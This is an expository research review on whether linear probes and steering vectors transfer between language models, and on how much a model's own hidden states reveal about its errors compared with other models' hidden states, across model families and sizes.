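A probe's weights can't be moved directly to another model. Hidden states in Qwen3-0.6B have 1,024 numbers and those in Phi-3.5-mini have 3,072, so *w* · *h* is undefined if the weights *w* come from one model and the hidden state *h* from the other. Even if the lengths match, the 500th number in one model has no fixed relation to the 500th in the other.

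Researchers can connect two models by running both on the same text and fitting a linear map between their hidden states. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) does this with neutral text that needs no labels. Suppose the map from model B to model A is *h*_A ≈ *M h*_B + *c*. A probe trained on A then gives

*w* · *h*_A + *b* ≈ (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *h*_B + (*w* · *c* + *b*),

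so its weights for B are *M*ᵀ*w*. A steering direction instead needs the map from A to B, because it is a change to a hidden state, not a way of scoring one.

The two rules can give quite different vectors. Suppose B's hidden states are the same as A's, except that the first coordinate is doubled and the second is halved. A steering direction of (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 0.5) in B, while a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), which is 62° from the converted steering direction. In A, the probe gives the state (3, 2) a score of 5. That state becomes (6, 1) in B, where the converted probe also gives 5. Using (2, 0.5) as the weights would give 12.5.

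*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested whether a probe could transfer between two small research models from the Pythia family. When the 160-million-parameter model's hidden states were mapped into the space of the 70-million-parameter model, the smaller model's probe was about as accurate on them as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors for the language of a reply also transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The models in each pair belong to the same family, which probably makes a good map easier to find.

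These maps rely on the two models representing the same things. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) explicitly assumes that a shared set of features underlies the hidden states and that each model expresses these features in its own coordinates. A map would lose any feature that exists in only one of the models.

A map can also be accurate overall and still lose the information a probe uses. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) studied probes for truthfulness, safety and prompt injection, and found that better alignment between two models' hidden states did not mean better transfer. One likely reason is that a map could reproduce 99% of the variation in the hidden states and still miss the direction for truth, if that direction accounts for less than 1%. Difference-of-means probes transferred best on the main tasks. Alpman limited the study to reading hidden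 states, because preliminary attempts to write mapped vectors back into the model had failed criteria set in advance.

Villuri and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.990 on the logic task for a probe "trained on Qwen3-0.6B structures" and applied to Phi-3.5's hidden states, but this probably doesn't show transfer. They describe no map between the two models, and the probe could not be applied to Phi-3.5's hidden states without one. They most likely trained a new probe on those hidden states, using the same logical structures. The score is almost the same as the 0.989 that Qwen3-4B's own probe reached. The result therefore supports the claim that the pattern recurs in another model family, but not that a trained probe transfers.

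### Predicting one model's errors from another's hidden states

Researchers can compare models without a map between their hidden states by giving them the same questions. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using hidden states from either the target or another model given the same question. If the target's hidden states contain information about its own knowledge that other models' hidden states lack, the probe trained on the target's hidden states should be more accurate.

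The main targets were the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search, was another outside source of hidden states. Three datasets tested facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers trained logistic regressions on the last token of the question at every fifth layer and averaged AUROC over the layers.

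On the full test sets, other models' hidden states predicted a model's errors as well as its own did for two of the three models on facts and for all three on mathematics. Gemma's own hidden states were better at predicting its errors on facts, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors. Gemma's advantage may therefore come from representing questions better rather than from having more information about itself.

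Ashuach and colleagues attribute the lack of a gap to agreement between models. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If two models were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on only 52% of questions. Because the models agree so often, a probe that predicts whether Gemma will succeed also predicts Llama's result fairly well.

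The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows how far the target's own probe beat the best outside probe in AUROC, in a version of the experiment that added Qwen3 32B.

| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
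| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

When models disagreed on factual questions, each model's own hidden states had a small, statistically significant advantage on both datasets. This advantage first appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew in later layers, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts that one model had learned and the other hadn't. There was no such advantage on mathematics, possibly because any model's hidden states can reflect how difficult a problem is.

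Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%, measured as a share of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, which implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, all the own-model probes score between roughly 0.48 and 0.57 on disagreements in TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and only about 0.53 to 0.61 even at the best layers. The advantage is real, but when two models disagree, a model's own hidden states still poorly predict whether it is right.

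The test on disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If Llama's hidden states showed perfectly whether Llama would be right, a probe that used them to predict Gemma's results would be correct whenever the models agreed and wrong whenever they disagreed, so its AUROC on the disagreements would be 0. Gemma's own probe could score higher even if Gemma's hidden states contained nothing specific to Gemma. The experiment is still evidence that at least one model in a pair has information specific to itself, but it can't show which one. A better test would use all the questions and measure how much a probe trained on the other model's hidden states improves when the target model's hidden states are added.

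Much of the shared signal seems to come from the questions' topics. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, as in "This text discusses [Concept A], [Concept B], and [Concept C]", and trained new probes on the target's hidden states for this text. The new probes recovered about 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, and 54% on Mintaka. They did no better than chance on GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a term like "savings account" is little help in predicting how hard the calculation is.

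### Other models' failures as a baseline

A more direct way to measure shared difficulty is to count how many other models fail. Xia and colleagues did this with six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in their naming task. For each definition, they averaged the failures of five models to predict whether the sixth would fail to name the word. The table gives the AUROC of this consensus baseline and several other predictors, with ranges over the models and languages tested.

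| Predictor of naming failure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average failure of the other five models | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| P(True) | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Entropy over 20 sampled answers | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| Word features such as frequency and length, English | 0.60 to 0.61 |
| Word features such as frequency and length, Chinese | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.58 to 0.72 |

The consensus beat every probe, and in Chinese, four simple features of the word did too. Xia and colleagues conclude that the probe mostly detects how hard a word is for any model. They still consider it useful in practice because it needs only one pass through one model, but they don't treat it as evidence of self-knowledge.

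The consensus baseline has an unfair advantage as a detector because it requires someone to know the right answer and mark five other models' attempts, so nobody could use it this way on a question whose answer is unknown. Four of the six models also belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so errors by closely related models help to predict a model's own. The baseline is better understood as a measure of how predictable a model's errors are without access to its internals. A probe score of 0.90 on these words would still not be evidence of anything specific to the probed model.

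### Reusing text and annotations across models

Models can also be connected through text, because one model can process what another has written. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe, along with adapters, on each of five models to detect invented names and dates. They then passed every model's answers through each of the others. A probe's AUROC on another model's answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. This method needs no map between models, because each probe is used only with the model it was trained on.

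A probe on a model that reads another model's answer can't use the writing model's hidden states, so it has to rely on the text and on the reading model's information about the claim. Such a probe works nearly as well as one on the writing model, which suggests that these probes mostly detect implausible claims and that any uncertainty in the writing model that the text doesn't show contributes little. Obeso and colleagues likewise conclude that the signal is largely independent of which model wrote the text.

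The researchers also tested whether a probe can learn from another model's annotated answers. They trained a probe for Mistral Small 24B on either Mistral's own answers or those of Llama 3.1 8B, and the two AUROC scores were within 0.02 of each other. In both cases, the hidden states came from running Mistral on the text. Reusing annotations saves money because checking every entity by web search is the expensive part, and the researchers have released theirs for others to use.

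Labels can be reused across models if they describe something that doesn't depend on the model, such as whether a cited court case exists. A label recording that Llama answered a question correctly can't be reused for Mistral, which may get the same question wrong. For probes that predict a model's own success, researchers therefore need to grade each model's answers separately.

### Differences between families

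Even when a result holds across models, their probes may not work equally well. Kazei found that models differ widely in how much their hidden states improve predictions of correctness beyond what features of the prompt provide. The middle columns give the probe's lead, in percentage points, over the best predictor that uses only the prompt, on samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how much of the probe's lead over always guessing the more common label remained on datasets it was not trained on.

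| Model | Lead on PopQA | Lead on TriviaQA | Lead kept on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 | 81% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 | −14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | not tested | not tested | −54% |

Llama's probes led by an average of 18.9 points on their own datasets and 15.2 points on the others. The negative figures mean that the Qwen and Gemma probes did worse than guessing, on average, on new datasets. Gemma's failure is more informative because its probes had the largest lead of the three models on their own data. Qwen's probes had only a small lead on their own data, which makes the percentage unstable.

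Size doesn't explain Llama's advantage, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and its lead was only 1.4 points above Qwen3-1.7B's. Refusals explain only about a sixth of Llama's lead within a dataset. They might explain more of its transfer across datasets, because Llama refuses often and a probe that detects refusals could work on every dataset that counts them as wrong. Kazei lists a transfer test for Llama's refusal probe as future work.

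Kazei's preferred explanation is that Llama 3's factuality stage taught the model when to refuse. To learn this, a model has to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and training could make that distinction easier to read in its hidden states. Post-training can change related behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same. Xia and colleagues found a persistent naming failure rate of 24.7% in Qwen2.5 14B and 11.6% in R1-Distill-14B, a version given further training in reasoning. The rates of reported tip-of-the-tongue states also differed between the two.

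Still, the evidence for Kazei's explanation is thin. Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ in pre-training data and design as well as in post-training. Results from larger models don't clearly fit either. If post-training gave Llama unusually clear information about its own knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B should have stood out in the experiment by Ashuach and colleagues. But on the full test sets, other models' hidden states predicted its errors about as well as its own did, and the advantage of its own hidden states on disagreements was not consistently larger than Gemma's.

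Cohen and colleagues' results slightly support this explanation, since their probes improved after post-training in Llama but not in Qwen. However, much of Llama's gain was in mathematics, and a training stage about facts would not be expected to affect mathematics most.

A direct test would be to repeat Kazei's measurements on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, leaving refusals out of both versions. If the base model's hidden states already beat prompt features by 20 points, the factuality stage can't be the cause. A much smaller lead would suggest that post-training is the cause, but wouldn't show which stage is responsible.

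### Larger models

The clearest trend with model size is in whether probes trained on plain statements also work on negated ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained new probes for each of eight Llama models on six topics. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC on the negated statements was above 0.5.

| Model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
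| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend can't be attributed to size alone, because the Llama 3.1 models are also a generation newer. The newer 8B model did as well as the older 13B one. The threshold for success is also very low, since an AUROC of 0.51 would meet it.

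The choice of layer may partly explain Llama 2 7B's complete failure. Bao and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama 2 7B, that separation peaked clearly for only one topic. Poulis and colleagues found that their probes on Llama 3.1 8B handled negation only from the middle layers on. Testing every layer would show whether Llama 2 7B lacks a consistent direction or has one in another layer.

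Other results on size are mixed. In the naming task, Xia and colleagues found that the English probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.70 for the 72B model, and from 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.72 for the 70B model. The Chinese probe's AUROC stayed at 0.67 for Qwen and rose only from 0.65 to 0.67 for Llama. Ashuach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3 32B to that in their smaller models, and its own hidden states gave no advantage on the full test sets.

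Even when a probe is more accurate in a larger model, the hidden states may not add more information beyond the model's output, because the output usually improves too. In the logic task, the probe's lead over the answer margin almost disappeared in the larger Qwen3 models, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a clear lead for facts in Qwen3 32B. Whether the lead shrinks with model size therefore seems to depend on the task.

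Size also matters when one model reads another's text. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, and that all the probes did worse on answers written by larger models. A large model's answer may include a correct but obscure fact that a smaller model never learned, and a probe on the smaller model can't distinguish that fact from a fabrication. Probes on larger models may do better partly because their adapters have more trainable weights.

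*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting false claims in long answers from open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters, the largest in this line of work. Its probes were competitive with methods that sample many answers and used up to 100 times less computation. They also worked on text from models outside their training data, using hidden states from smaller open models that processed the text. This makes it practical to check a very large model's answers, but results obtained this way are not evidence about that model's own hidden states.

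### Closed models

Only the developer of a closed model can study its hidden states directly. Anthropic's early work on P(IK) used base models, but a more recent result concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model. Kazei writes that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that this model declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar names suppress the refusal. On this account, the model invents an answer when the suppression goes wrong.

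Ferrando and colleagues had found similar features in Gemma 2, so the pattern appears in both an open model and a closed one from different developers. But Kazei found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, which tries to answer unless a question sounds recent. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma and Claude because it refuses so often, though a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that the same features are responsible.

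The Claude result concerns how the model decides whether to answer. It doesn't show how accurately a probe on Claude's hidden states would predict wrong answers, or how much it would improve on the output probabilities alone. Outsiders can't run such a probe, but they can test whether closed models behave like open ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this when they found that GPT-5.2 was also more confident in an answer placed in the assistant's turn. Outsiders can also have an open model read a closed model's answers, which tests the claims in the text but doesn't examine the closed model's hidden states.

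Even a developer with full access can't assume that a probe will work on the next release. Alpman notes that probes used for monitoring need retraining when the model changes, and that by then the original training data may have been deleted or be off limits for privacy reasons. A map fitted on neutral text could help, but without some labelled examples from the new model, the developer couldn't directly check that the probe still works.
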